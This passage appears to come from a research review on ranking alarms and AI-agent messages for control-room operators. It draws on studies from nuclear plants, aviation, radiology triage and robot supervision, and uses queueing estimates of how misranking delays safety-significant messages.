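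That last condition matters because, as exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* points out, a plant can measure the split by counting either the alarms that engineers have configured or the alarms that reach the operator. Even if engineers have configured few high-priority alarms, the operator can still get many in a week if one has a faulty sensor and sounds every few minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends tracking both measures, but lists the 5/15/80 target under alarms that reach the operator.

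Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* recommends intervening when more than 15% of alarms are high priority or less than 50% are low priority.

### Filtering, suppression and shelving

Priority decides which alarm comes first, but a plant can also keep alarms off the main display. The vocabulary varies between documents. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate uses these definitions:

| Method | Who removes the alarm | Where the operator can find it |
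|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Software | Nowhere |
| Suppression | Software, using rules that engineers wrote in advance | More detailed displays |
| Shelving | The operator, by hand | A separate list of shelved alarms |

The directorate advises against filtering and describes shelving as a last resort for nuisance alarms that the software has failed to catch. The IChemE Safety Centre uses "suppress" for any way of keeping an active alarm from the operator, including shelving and "suppression by design", in which the rules are part of the system. A shelved alarm should have a safeguard such as a time limit, so that it returns even if the operator forgets it.

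Suppression by design depends on knowing what the plant is doing. An emergency shutdown stops pumps and lowers pressures, which sets off many expected alarms. The directorate recommends suppressing those and showing faults in the shutdown itself, such as a valve that has failed to close. Software can also suppress alarms that follow predictably from a known cause. If a pump trips, the operator sees "pump trip" but not the resulting low-flow alarm. When a tank passes its second, higher limit, the alarm for the first limit is redundant.

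The NRC report also describes rules that add alarms. One kind raises an alarm when an expected event does not happen, for example when the control rods have not all reached the bottom of the reactor core within a set time. The same kind of rule would help operators notice when an agent has stopped reporting.

The directorate also wants a set of "key alarms" that remain visible and usable during an alarm flood. This set must include all important safety alarms. It serves much the same purpose as a bypass in a flow gate.

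### Experiments that ranked alarms

Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 alarms in ten minutes they did significantly worse, but their performance was about 40% better when the display grouped the alarms by priority. This fits the queueing arithmetic, in which priority ordering helps most when the operator is close to overload.

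In the late 1980s, Fujita tested a Japanese alarm system that changed each alarm's priority according to the state of the plant. Alarms were red if the operator had to act, yellow if an automatic system needed to start, and green if they only reported status. Nine professional crews, each with three experienced operators, used both this system and one without these features in simulated accidents.

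The ranked system helped the crews detect a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios and take control actions sooner in two of four, but it did not help them identify the initial fault any faster. Fujita concluded that the system reduced "mental fixation" on the first problem. Operators tend to stay with their current task, as the task-switching experiments found, so a ranking that draws them to a new danger could be more useful than one that helps them start. However, the experiment compared whole systems, and Fujita's also reduced the number of high-priority alarms, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the colours and how much from having fewer red alarms.

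In a 1992 American industry study, 15 licensed operators picked out information from several alarm displays. In one display, software suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Operators using it missed half as many unusual alarms as those using an ordinary panel. One operator objected to the suppression because the timing of the expected alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

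Tests in Norway at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme, were less encouraging. Its HALO system removed about half the alarms. In an early test, students viewing static displays identified some faults more accurately with the shorter lists. A later test used a moving simulation, with seven crews of two operators and 12 scenarios. Crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of late ones, when more alarms were active. Removing alarms made little difference, but the displays also differed in format, so this result is hard to interpret.

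### Six crews from a Finnish plant

The NRC study varied each feature separately to try to solve that problem. O'Hara and colleagues brought 12 professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland to Halden's full control-room simulator, in six crews of two. Each crew completed 16 scenarios, for 96 trials in all. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and ranged from a simple turbine trip to a ruptured steam-generator tube.

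The researchers changed three features of the alarm system:

- **Display.** The first version gave about 1,400 alarms fixed positions on a set of tiles. The second had tiles for the important alarms and text lists for the rest. The third replaced the tiles with alarms built into diagrams of the plant.
- **Reduction.** The software left all the alarms in place, identified nuisance alarms (about half the total), or identified both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three quarters).
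- **Availability.** The system either moved these less important alarms to a separate low-priority list that was always in view, which the study called dynamic prioritisation, or suppressed them and showed them only on request.

The crews used eight combinations of these features, each in one simple and one complex scenario. The researchers scored how close the plant stayed to its ideal course and how many of the right steps the crew took. To measure situation awareness, they stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens, and asked the operators what had happened, what was happening and what would happen next. The operators also rated their own workload during these pauses.

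Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. No alarm feature had a significant effect on the plant score, and the effects on the other measures were modest and inconsistent. With the mixed display, crews scored 76 out of 100 for their actions when the software dealt with both nuisance and redundant alarms, and 68 when it dealt only with nuisance alarms. But they scored about as well with no alarm reduction as with the most, so it is hard to attribute the higher score to the reduction.

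Operators had better situation awareness with suppression than with the low-priority list early in a scenario, but worse awareness later. The researchers could not explain the early advantage. The later disadvantage may have arisen because operators use minor alarms to confirm that a shutdown is going as expected. Workload was slightly lower with suppression (37 against 39) when the software dealt only with nuisance alarms, but higher (41 against 37) when it dealt with redundant alarms as well.

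These differences should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers ran many statistical tests and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, so some of the findings are probably flukes. With only six crews, the study could also have missed moderate real effects.

O'Hara and colleagues think the small differences were genuine. All the alarm systems were well designed, and the operators could make up for a weak display by using trend graphs and plant diagrams. One operator said he stopped using the alarms once he knew what the disturbance was. All the displays, including those with no alarm reduction, showed priority by colour, so the study tested holding alarms back and provides little evidence on whether ranking them helps.

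### What the operators preferred

The operators' opinions were much more clear-cut than their performance scores. Ten of the 12 preferred the greatest reduction in alarms, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Ten also preferred suppression to the separate low-priority list. They found little of use in that list and worried that it might distract someone or be read by mistake.

This gives some support for a flow gate that hides waiting messages but lets the operator open them. However, the operators did not want alarms to disappear completely. Several worried that the more aggressive rules might remove something important, and one said he preferred maximum reduction on the assumption that the logic was "100 percent correct". Nobody identified an important alarm that the rules had removed in the 16 scenarios.

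They also did not want anyone to adjust the level of reduction during operation, because a colleague might assume a different setting and misread the situation. The same could happen if one operator muted an agent without telling the others, so the whole crew would need to see such settings.

Eight of the 12 liked the mixed display best. Tiles worked well in a flood of alarms because operators could recognise an alarm by its position without reading it. Text lists showed the order and time of events, which helped with diagnosis, but took too long to read when there were many alarms. Operators were reluctant to scroll, and most stopped when the workload was high.

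### Warnings, cautions and advisories in the cockpit

Airliners rank alerts by how soon the crew must respond. Under American and European certification rules, a warning, such as one for an engine fire, requires immediate awareness and response. A caution requires immediate awareness but a later response. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, so pilots can judge the urgency before they read the text.

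Many airliners also inhibit minor alerts from about 80 knots on the runway until the aircraft has climbed away. An alert at high speed might prompt a pilot to stop, which can be more dangerous than taking off with a minor fault. In effect, this is a flow gate with a bypass for serious warnings. It works partly because take-off is short and the software can detect when it ends, whereas a disturbance in a power plant has no predictable end.

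In 2009, an inhibition rule silenced the stall warning on Air France Flight 447 while the aircraft was still stalled. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. During the stall, the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the aircraft's software treated readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, which stopped the warning. France's accident investigators found that when a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

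The rule was reasonable for most flights, because the sensor that measures this angle is unreliable at very low speeds. But it removed the warning when the stall was deepest, and made the correct action seem to cause the problem. A flow gate that discards messages because they are based on doubtful data could fail in the same way, since sensors are most likely to give strange readings when something is seriously wrong.

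The wording of an alert can matter as well as its rank. In a 1989 experiment described in the NRC report, 12 pilots flying simulated fighter missions did better with complete warning messages than with abbreviated ones. A picture of the switch they had to press brought no further benefit. Shortening agent messages too much to save reading time could similarly hurt operators' performance.

### Could AI filter the alarms?

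Bye argues that operators often recognise the plant's state from the pattern of alarms, and that a language model could in principle filter alarms by reading them together in the same way. Bye reports no test of the idea.

The main obstacle is reliability. Bye writes that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If a flood contains 100 alarms, five of them serious, a filter that judges each one correctly 94% of the time will misjudge about six on average. If its errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that it will misjudge at least one of the five serious alarms.

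The harm from this depends on what the filter controls. If it only highlights alarms on a second screen and leaves the ordinary display unchanged, a mistake deprives the operator of a useful hint, although an operator who relies on the highlights may stop checking the other alarms. If the filter can remove alarms, the operator may never see one removed by mistake.

Bye distinguishes language models from more conventional machine learning, which engineers can check to some extent because the same input gives the same output. Limiting a system's inputs and outputs also makes it easier to test. A written suppression rule, such as "hide low flow after a pump trip", is easy to test in this way, but a model that reads free text and explains its ranking in free text is much harder to test because engineers cannot list everything it might receive.

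### From alarms to agent messages

Agents could attach to each message the information that rationalisation requires for each alarm: the consequence of doing nothing, the time left and the recommended action. Software could then apply a priority matrix, and reject a message marked urgent if it recommends no action. But an agent would have to estimate the consequence afresh for every message, often during a disturbance, whereas specialists work out an alarm's consequence once, without time pressure, and the plant uses their answer for years.

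An alarm can be false because a sensor has failed, and software can often catch this by comparing its reading with another sensor's. An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate readings. Suppose it wrongly attributes the slow rise in flow into the reactor's cooling circuit to a scheduled test. Its message will have a low priority, and checking the sensor will not reveal the mistake. An ordinary alarm on the same flow would still sound once the flow crossed the limit, which is a good reason to keep the plant's alarms separate from any system that ranks agent messages.

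Suppressing redundant messages is also riskier with agents. Engineers know that a pump trip causes low flow, so they can safely hide the low-flow alarm, but two similar agent messages may conflict. The Loviisa crews could find much of what the software had suppressed by looking at their other displays. If an agent has connected three small changes in different systems, such displays will show the readings too, but the connection may exist only in the message that the gate is holding.

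The limit on urgent alarms is easier to apply to agents. A designer could track the share of messages that each agent marks as urgent, and investigate any agent that exceeds an agreed limit. The right limit may not be 5%, because that figure rests on the assumption that every alarm needs a response, while many agent messages only inform. A fixed quota would also be dangerous in a real emergency, when most messages may deserve a high priority. The limit would work better as a check on normal operation, like the action limits for alarms.

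Agent output most resembles the text lists, the part of the alarm display that the Loviisa operators abandoned under pressure. An alarm in those lists took up only one line, far less than an agent's message in Hildebrandt's flood scenario. Putting such messages in the right order might not be enough if operators stop reading lists. A fixed tile for each plant system could light up when an agent sends an urgent message about that system, and the operator could select the tile to open the message. The operators at Halden sometimes had trouble getting from a tile to the matching line in the list when many alarms were coming in, so this direct link would matter most in a flood.

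## Who decides what is safety-significant, and what happens when the ranking is wrong?

A tile can light up for an urgent message only if something has already classified the message as urgent. Specialists judge the urgency of alarms in advance, but they cannot do this for an agent's messages, so a ranker has to classify each message as it arrives. The ranker could be a set of fixed rules, the agent that wrote the message, a separate model, a summarising agent or the operator.

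### Five possible rankers

In the earlier example, the flow of water into the reactor's cooling circuit has risen for three hours with no matching rise in the flow out. A fixed rule might give top priority to any message about the circuit if inflow exceeds outflow by a set amount for half an hour. Like a bypass test based on plant readings, such a rule is unaffected by dramatic wording but covers only what its designers foresaw. A leak that stays just below the set amount, or first shows up as slightly higher humidity, would not trigger it.

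The agent that writes the message has the most information about the finding, including which readings it checked and which explanations it ruled out. However, a wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong rating, as in the earlier case of an agent that mistakes the leak for a scheduled test. The agent may also know little about what other agents have found. An agent that specializes in ventilation might rate a failed fan as urgent because it is the worst problem in that system, even though the leak is more dangerous.

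A separate model could read every message and rate them all on the same scale. Unless it can also query the plant, its ratings depend on what the agents wrote. If it uses the same language model as the agents, it may also make the same mistakes. Hildebrandt proposes a related check, in which a small evaluator, a fixed rule or a reviewer agent assesses each substantive contribution to the discussion and suggests who should speak next. This check assesses whether the discussion is making progress, not how dangerous a finding is, and Hildebrandt warns that it cannot guarantee correctness.

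The SA Bridge is the agent that condenses the other agents' output, and the operator reads its summaries instead of the original messages. *HSI Architecture* describes its display as the main interface between the agents and the operator. Even if the SA Bridge adds no analysis of its own, it has to judge which findings are important enough to include. An operator with time to scroll can still find a message at the bottom of a list, but a finding that the SA Bridge leaves out does not appear on the main display.

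Operators have context that the software may lack, such as a colleague's recent mention of a scheduled test or a strange noise from the pump room. But operators have to read a message before they can rank it, which uses the time that ranking is supposed to save. It may work better for the software to propose an order and the operator to correct it, for example by moving everything about one plant system to the top.

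### What a typed message adds

Suppose an agent writes, "Flow into the circuit has been creeping up and is worth watching." To rank this, software has to work out how fast the flow is rising, when the agent checked it and how serious "worth watching" is. A typed message puts the same finding into separate fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Trend analysis |
| Observation | Inflow up 8% in three hours, outflow unchanged |
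| Source | The two flow sensors, by name |
| Time of reading | 14:02 |
| Interpretation | Possible leak |
| Consequence if nobody acts | Loss of cooling water |
| Time left to act | About 60 minutes |

Software can now sort messages by time left, or apply the alarm engineers' rule that combines consequence and time. It can also lower the rank of a message with an outdated reading, and detect when two messages cite the same sensor.

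The observation is more trustworthy than the other fields because it comes from the plant, while the interpretation, the consequence and the time left are the agent's estimates. A tidy format can make those estimates look like measurements. Hildebrandt wants every tool result an agent uses to include its source, time, query and scope. An alarm agent can then make authoritative statements about the alarms it has just looked up, but not about what caused them. A ranker could likewise give more weight to a confirmed reading than to a theory about it.

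None of the wiki's five message types covers objections, so the adversarial reviewer's most important messages would have no obvious type. A designer could add an objection type with a field for the disputed claim.

### How a summary can lose a warning

Suppose one agent reports the rising flow as a possible leak. The alarm agent reports no active alarms on the circuit, and the procedure agent mentions that a scheduled test could explain the rise. A summariser might condense these messages to "Flow slightly high, probably due to the scheduled test; no alarms." This keeps most of the content but omits that one agent suspects a leak and that nobody has checked whether the test is running.

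Hildebrandt describes two ways this can happen. Agents may adopt each other's framing and stop disagreeing before the evidence justifies it, so there is no disagreement left to summarise. Or the agent that combines their findings may leave out a minority objection. A ranker that works from the summary would then give the leak a low priority, which would be correct for the text it was given.

Repeated summarising makes the problem worse. If each new summary has an 80% chance of keeping a weak signal from the previous one, the signal has a 33% chance of surviving five rounds. Summarising the original messages each time would avoid this compounding loss, but it would take more computing and might exceed the amount of text the model can handle.

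Hildebrandt recommends that summaries have separate places for decisions, open questions, unresolved disagreements, sources and stale information. Agents should also be able to object that a summary has lost an important distinction. A further safeguard would be to rank each summary by its most serious unresolved claim. The summary of the three messages above would then rank as a possible leak until someone confirmed that the test was running.

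### What misranking costs

The two-class queue from earlier can show how much delay ranking errors cause. Significant messages arrive at 0.1 per minute and routine ones at 0.7, and the operator spends an average of one minute on each message. All waits are means in minutes.

| Ranking | Upper class | Lower class | All significant messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Perfect | 0.89 | 4.44 | 0.89 |
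| One significant message in five ranked as routine | 0.87 | 4.35 | 1.57 |
| 30% of routine messages promoted | 1.16 | 5.80 | 1.16 |
| Both errors | 1.13 | 5.63 | 2.03 |
| Every message promoted | 4.00 | – | 4.00 |

If the ranker treats one in five significant messages as routine, those messages wait 4.35 minutes, longer than they would with no ranking. The average wait for all significant messages is still only 1.57 minutes, so a designer who looked only at that average would see a big improvement and miss the significant messages that the ranking had delayed.

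With the five-minute limit used earlier, the operator would open at least 29% of the misranked messages too late. Across all significant messages, the late share would be at least 6.5%, compared with 0.9% under a perfect ranking.

Promoting routine messages does less harm at first than ranking a significant message too low, but it makes that error worse. When the ranker makes both errors, a misranked significant message waits 5.63 minutes because it is also behind the promoted routine messages.

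In this model, a ranking shortens the average wait for significant messages as long as it promotes a larger share of them than of routine messages. If the two shares are equal, the ranking is no better than chance and the average stays at 4 minutes. If dramatic wording led a ranker to promote 60% of routine messages but only 30% of significant ones, the ranking would be worse than chance, and the average wait for significant messages would rise to 5.5 minutes.

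Misranking does the most harm when the operator is busiest. If routine messages arrived at 0.85 a minute, the significant messages that the ranker missed would wait about 21 minutes.

### Priority inflation

Agents that rate their own messages may gradually mark more of them as urgent. An instruction never to miss a danger could cause this, because an agent can violate it by underrating a message but not by overrating one.

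Suppose seven agents write equal shares of the routine messages. If one of them marks everything as urgent, its routine messages wait 1 minute instead of 4.44. Significant messages wait 1 minute instead of 0.89, which the operator would hardly notice. With three such agents, significant messages wait 1.33 minutes, with five they wait 2 minutes, and with all seven they wait 4. Most of the added delay comes from the last few agents, so a designer who waits for delays to appear will react late. The limit on each agent's share of urgent messages, suggested earlier, would reveal the problem sooner.

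### Would a second ranker help?

Suppose two rankers each miss 20% of significant messages and promote 30% of routine ones, and their errors are independent. The interface could promote a message if either ranker rates it urgent, or only if both do.

| Rule | Significant messages missed | Routine messages promoted | Mean wait, all significant messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranker | 20% | 30% | 2.03 min |
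| Either ranker | 4% | 51% | 1.70 min |
| Both rankers | 36% | 9% | 2.24 min |

In this example, it is better to promote a message if either ranker calls it urgent, even though this puts about half of the routine messages in the upper class. However, the few significant messages that both rankers miss would wait 7.3 minutes.

These figures hold only if the two rankers make errors independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing and the wait would stay at 2.03 minutes. When the first ranker is a language model, a fixed rule that reads plant data is therefore likely to be a better second ranker than another copy of the same model. The rule could set a minimum priority that no agent can lower.

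### Imperfect triage in radiology

Researchers have studied ranking errors most thoroughly in the software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list. In their 2023 queueing model, Thompson and colleagues calculate the average wait for diseased patients as

W_D = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

Se is the sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the software flags. W₊ and W₋ are the mean waits for flagged and unflagged scans. The 1.57 minutes above comes from the same calculation.

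The software saves no time if it flags nothing or if it flags everything, so the best setting lies in between.

Mastrianni and colleagues varied the setting of software that detects strokes caused by a blocked artery. Patients with these strokes saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans it checked that did not show such a stroke. At that setting, patients with a type of bleeding that no software was checking for waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without the stroke software. With more false flags, their delay grew to about 50 minutes. The stroke software checks only one kind of scan, so when it flags too many, that kind goes ahead of all the others. Similarly, an agent that marks all its messages as urgent would put them ahead of other agents' messages.

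When Mastrianni and colleagues added a second program to flag the bleeding and set the stroke software so strictly that it flagged nothing, stroke patients waited longer than they would have with no software, even though stroke is the most urgent condition in the model. In a control room, a serious finding that a cautious agent leaves unflagged could similarly wait behind less serious findings that other agents mark as urgent.

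Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared an earlier version of this model with records from a Chicago hospital that had introduced software that flags scans for blood clots in the lungs. They analysed 11,252 scans from before and after the change and measured how long patients with clots waited for a first report.

| | Before | After | Observed saving | Predicted saving |
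|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (not significant) | 2.1 min |

New scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the software helped when the department was busier, as queueing theory predicts. The estimate for working hours is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 39 minutes. Other changes at the hospital may also have contributed. The researchers excluded about a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible.

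Ranking agent messages would be harder than what this ranker did. It checked for one condition in one type of scan, which made up about 2% of the radiologists' work. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the clot-free scans it checked, but those false flags were only about 0.2% of the whole queue. Software that rated every agent message would have many more chances to promote the wrong one.

### How accurately can language models rank severity?

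Nobody appears to have published a test of how well language models rank control-room messages by severity, even in 2025 or 2026. Hildebrandt proposes replaying past events and simulating alarm floods, and lists measures such as the number of unsupported claims and the rate of omissions in summaries, but does not list ranking accuracy.

The queueing model shows that a designer would need several figures, including the share of significant messages that the ranker promotes and the share of routine messages that it promotes by mistake. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between them. In the example queue, a ranker that labeled every message routine would be right 87.5% of the time but would promote none of the significant messages.

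The neutral and dramatic versions suggested earlier for testing operators could also show whether wording alone changes a model's ranking. If it does, the model has the same weakness that Hildebrandt fears in human readers.

### When a correct cue hides something worse

Even an accurate ranking can cause people to miss things. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them military personnel, searched a virtual landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed arrows pointing towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier.

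On 10% of trials, the landscape also contained a nuclear device, which was always close to a tank or a soldier and was never cued by the display. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took precedence over everything else, and they gave it higher contrast to make it stand out more.

The arrows made mines much faster to find, and participants detected nearly all the expected tanks and soldiers. But they found the nuclear device only 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, and 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. The arrow always pointed to a real target, so incorrect cues did not cause the extra misses. Participants often reported the cued target without noticing the more important one nearby.

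Participants could report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank first could not go on to find the device. An operator, though, can keep reading after the first message. The tanks and soldiers also looked different, which may have contributed to the gap. Still, the 28% miss rate near uncued soldiers suggests that the device's rarity contributed to misses even without an arrow, although participants knew that the device had priority.

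Yeh and colleagues tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a list. The closest equivalent in a control room would be an important highlighted message next to an unexpected, more important one that isn't highlighted. Highlighting the first message might make the operator less likely to read the second than if neither were highlighted. A ranker that handles common problems well could therefore make rare ones easier to miss.

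### When robots do not report their failures

*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested a different error, in which some requests for help never reached the operator. Forty-eight people each supervised six simulated robots for 15 minutes while the robots searched an office building for victims. The main task was to spot victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map. The secondary task was to rescue robots that had lost their camera picture or their position on the map, or were responding late to commands.

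Half the participants had an open queue, which showed the status of every robot as a coloured tile and let them choose which one to help. The other half had a forced "shortest job first" queue, which showed one failed robot at a time, starting with the kind of failure that was usually quickest to fix, and did not show the next until the participant had dealt with that one. With each queue, the system reported 90% of failures to some participants and 50% to others.

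The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

| Measure | Reporting 90% or 50% of failures | Open or forced queue |
|---|---|---|
| Victims that appeared on the cameras | More with 90% (p = 0.03) | More with open (p = 0.02) |
| Share of those victims marked | Lower with 90% (p = 0.02) | Similar |
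| Robot failures fixed | More with 90% (p = 0.02) | Similar |
| Robots selected through the queue | No significant difference | More with open (p < 0.001) |
| Robots selected through the cameras | More with 50% (p = 0.07) | More with forced (p = 0.04) |

With more complete reporting, participants fixed more robots but marked a smaller share of the victims that appeared. Chien and colleagues suggest that the steady stream of failure reports drew attention away from the main task. If so, accurate messages about a secondary problem can harm performance on the main task when there are enough of them.

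Working robots explore more, so more victims appeared on the cameras when the system reported 90% of failures. This could also explain why participants found a lower share of victims, even if they did not find fewer. For example, a participant who marks 20 victims has found 80% of 25 but only 50% of 40. The paper does not report how many victims participants marked.

The effects of reporting appeared mainly in the open queue, where they narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.051 for victims and 0.055 for failures). Chien and colleagues conclude that the forced queue gives steadier performance. But with only 48 people divided among four conditions, the lack of a significant difference in the forced queue is weak evidence that reporting had no effect there.

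Workload differed more clearly. When 90% of failures were reported, participants rated the open queue as more demanding than the forced one (p = 0.01), but when 50% were reported, the ratings were similar. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), an earlier report on what seems to be the same experiment, also found that the two queues performed equally well and that more frequent alerts raised workload.

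The experiment's forced queue ranked failures by how long they took to fix, and its "unreliable" system left failures out instead of putting them in the wrong order. The experiment therefore did not test misranking by safety significance. The unreliable system is closer to an agent that fails to report a problem, or a summary that omits it.

### False alarms, trust and over-reliance

Participants with the open queue selected robots through the cameras more often when the system reported only half of the failures (p = 0.04). The researchers had told them that the queue was not perfectly reliable, and they could also use the cameras to find a robot in trouble. A control-room operator could also check the plant's own displays, but would need a reason to doubt the ranking, and a ranker that silently puts a serious message at the bottom does not provide one.

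False alarms are easier to notice than missed messages, and operators may respond by ignoring the urgent label. In the radiology simulations, the stroke software had the average accuracy of devices cleared in the US, catching 92.4% of cases and wrongly flagging 8.6% of other scans. If a ranker did equally well on agent messages, how often its urgent label was right would still depend on how common serious messages were.

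| Share of messages that are significant | Share of "urgent" labels that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8, as in the example queue | 61% |
| 1 in 100, as on a quiet day | 10% |

Over months of normal operation, an operator could learn that nine in ten urgent labels are wrong, and then have to trust the same label during a disturbance, when most are right. Requiring stronger evidence for the label in normal operation would reduce this problem, but more early signs of trouble would be missed.

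Graded warnings may also help. Chien and colleagues describe a 2004 driving study by Lee and colleagues in which collision warnings that grew stronger with the danger gave drivers a larger safety margin than less graduated warnings. Drivers also made fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance warnings and trusted the system more. An interface for agents could show "possible leak, unconfirmed" at a middle warning level and raise the level if a second sensor also detected a leak.

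Chien and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators who were poor at controlling their attention relied more on automated help, regardless of how reliable it was. Those operators may benefit most from a good ranking, but they may also be the least likely to notice when the ranking is wrong.

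## Do operators do better with an imposed order than with free choice?

Even an error-free ranking is useful only if operators do better with it than when they choose their own order. A few researchers have compared the two directly, mostly by having people supervise simulated robots, and found no clear advantage to an imposed order. Hospitals that reordered radiologists' lists, however, got urgent scans read sooner.

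### All the alarms at once, or one at a time

Alarm panels in nuclear plants usually show operators every active alarm and let them decide which to deal with first. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014), in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, asked whether people supervising robots would do better if software made that decision. Their "attention scheduling hypothesis" is that software can send a person to one particular robot after another without making the person less efficient. If this is true, designers can apply queueing theory to human operators much as they would to machines.

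Two experiments tested the hypothesis with the office-building search described earlier, in which people look for victims and rescue failed robots. The open queue again showed every robot's status, and the forced queue showed one failed robot at a time. Participants who could not rescue a robot could press a "Dead" button to remove it from the queue.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) originally reported the first experiment in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*. Thirty people supervised six robots for 15 minutes in each of three conditions: an open queue, a forced queue in order of arrival, and no alarm panel. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. The hypothesis therefore predicted that the two queues would work equally well.

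| Measure, in seconds | Open queue | Forced, first come | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time before participants selected failed robots | 933 | 1,120 | 1,210 |
| Total time before they selected robots with a victim in view | 1,303 | 1,548 | 1,559 |
| Total time robots went without attention | 1,741 | 1,887 | 1,629 |
| Mean time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 17.6 | 16.0 | 14.9 |

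The totals can exceed the 900 seconds of a session because several robots may be waiting at once.

Participants searched about the same area, found about the same number of victims and reported about the same workload in all three conditions. They got to failed robots sooner with the open queue than with no alarms (p = 0.021). Their time with the forced queue fell between the other two, and Lewis and colleagues report no significant difference from the open queue, despite the gap of 187 seconds.

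Participants did respond to victims significantly sooner with the open queue than with the forced one (p = 0.041). This is odd, because no alarm announced a victim in any condition. The forced queue seems to have slowed a task that it did not control.

After selecting a robot, participants took longest to mark the victim when they had the open queue. Lewis and colleagues treat this time as a sign of situation awareness, since the participant has to work out where the robot is and which way its camera is pointing. The three conditions did not differ significantly overall, but the open queue and no-alarm conditions did when compared directly (p = 0.025). The paper's summary table shows this difference in the opposite direction from the times in its text.

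The totals also show that the queue was short. Dividing the total wait by session length gives an average of 1.0 failed robots waiting to be selected with the open queue, 1.2 with the forced queue and 1.3 with no alarms. Participants therefore seldom had many failures to choose between. In a serious plant disturbance, an operator might have dozens of messages to choose from, and choosing well would be harder.

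### A better order for the forced queue

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) first reported the second experiment in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*. This time, some robots got stuck, and others had the camera, map or control problems described earlier. In a pre-test with ten people, lost map positions took the longest to fix, and stuck robots and frozen cameras took the least time.

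Thirty people then supervised eight robots with an open queue, a forced queue in order of arrival and a forced queue that put the quickest repairs first. This last order, shortest job first, gets the most repairs done in theory, so the researchers hypothesized that it would perform best. They told participants that finding victims was the main task and fixing robots was secondary.

| Measure | Open queue | Forced, shortest job first | Forced, first come |
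|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Time from selecting robots to marking victims (apparently a total) | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |

Participants with the open queue fixed significantly more failures than those with the first-come queue (p = 0.003), but not significantly more than those with shortest job first. The open-queue group also missed the most victims and was the most frustrated, although overall workload was similar in all three conditions. Distance did not differ significantly between conditions.

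Lewis and colleagues suggest that participants missed more victims with the open queue because choosing which robot to help, on top of helping it, left them less attention for the cameras. But participants marked about the same number of victims in every condition, so the extra misses imply that more victims came into view with the open queue. The robots travelled 9.6% further with it than with the first-come queue. If about 42 victims came into view with the first-come queue, a 9.6% increase would add four, which equals the whole difference in misses. Lewis and colleagues do not report how many victims came into view, so we cannot tell how much of the difference the extra distance explains.

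The best evidence about ordering itself comes from comparing the two forced queues, because they hid the same amount of information. Putting the quickest repairs first led to 8% more repairs, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and to fewer wrong marks (p = 0.012). It also led to more missed victims (p = 0.003).

Measuring performance by the number of repairs favors shortest job first, because that rule leaves slow repairs for last. An operator who fixes four stuck robots and leaves another lost on the map gets a higher count than one who fixes the lost robot and two stuck ones.

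The experiment does not show why shortest job first failed to beat the open queue. Participants may have chosen an order almost as good as the rule's. Or the rule's order may have been better, but being forced to follow it may have cancelled out the gain. A panel that showed every failure, with the quickest repair at the top, could have distinguished between these explanations, but neither experiment included one.

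The researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same data. In 2012, Chien and colleagues emphasised that shortest job first did not differ significantly from the best condition on any measure except missed victims, where it came second. Each of the other queues was worst on at least one measure. They concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the two experiments, taken together, did not confirm the hypothesis.

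The later conclusion is safer because shortest job first only tied, when in theory it should have won. With 30 people, a modest difference in either direction is also still possible.

### Why a forced queue might slow people down

One possible reason is that operators lose situation awareness with a forced queue, which shows them which robot to help but almost nothing about the others. At each switch, the operator has to match the robot to its camera picture, find it on the map and work out what it was doing. An operator who has been choosing from the full list may already know some of this.

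Switching itself also hurts performance, but it may do so less when people choose for themselves. They can wait for a convenient moment, or fix two stuck robots in a row using the same steps. Lewis and colleagues suggest that shortest job first recovers some of this benefit because it tends to group similar failures together, whereas order of arrival mixes them up.

Or operators may disagree with the queue. Someone who thinks another robot needs help more urgently may ignore the alarm, or follow it reluctantly and late.

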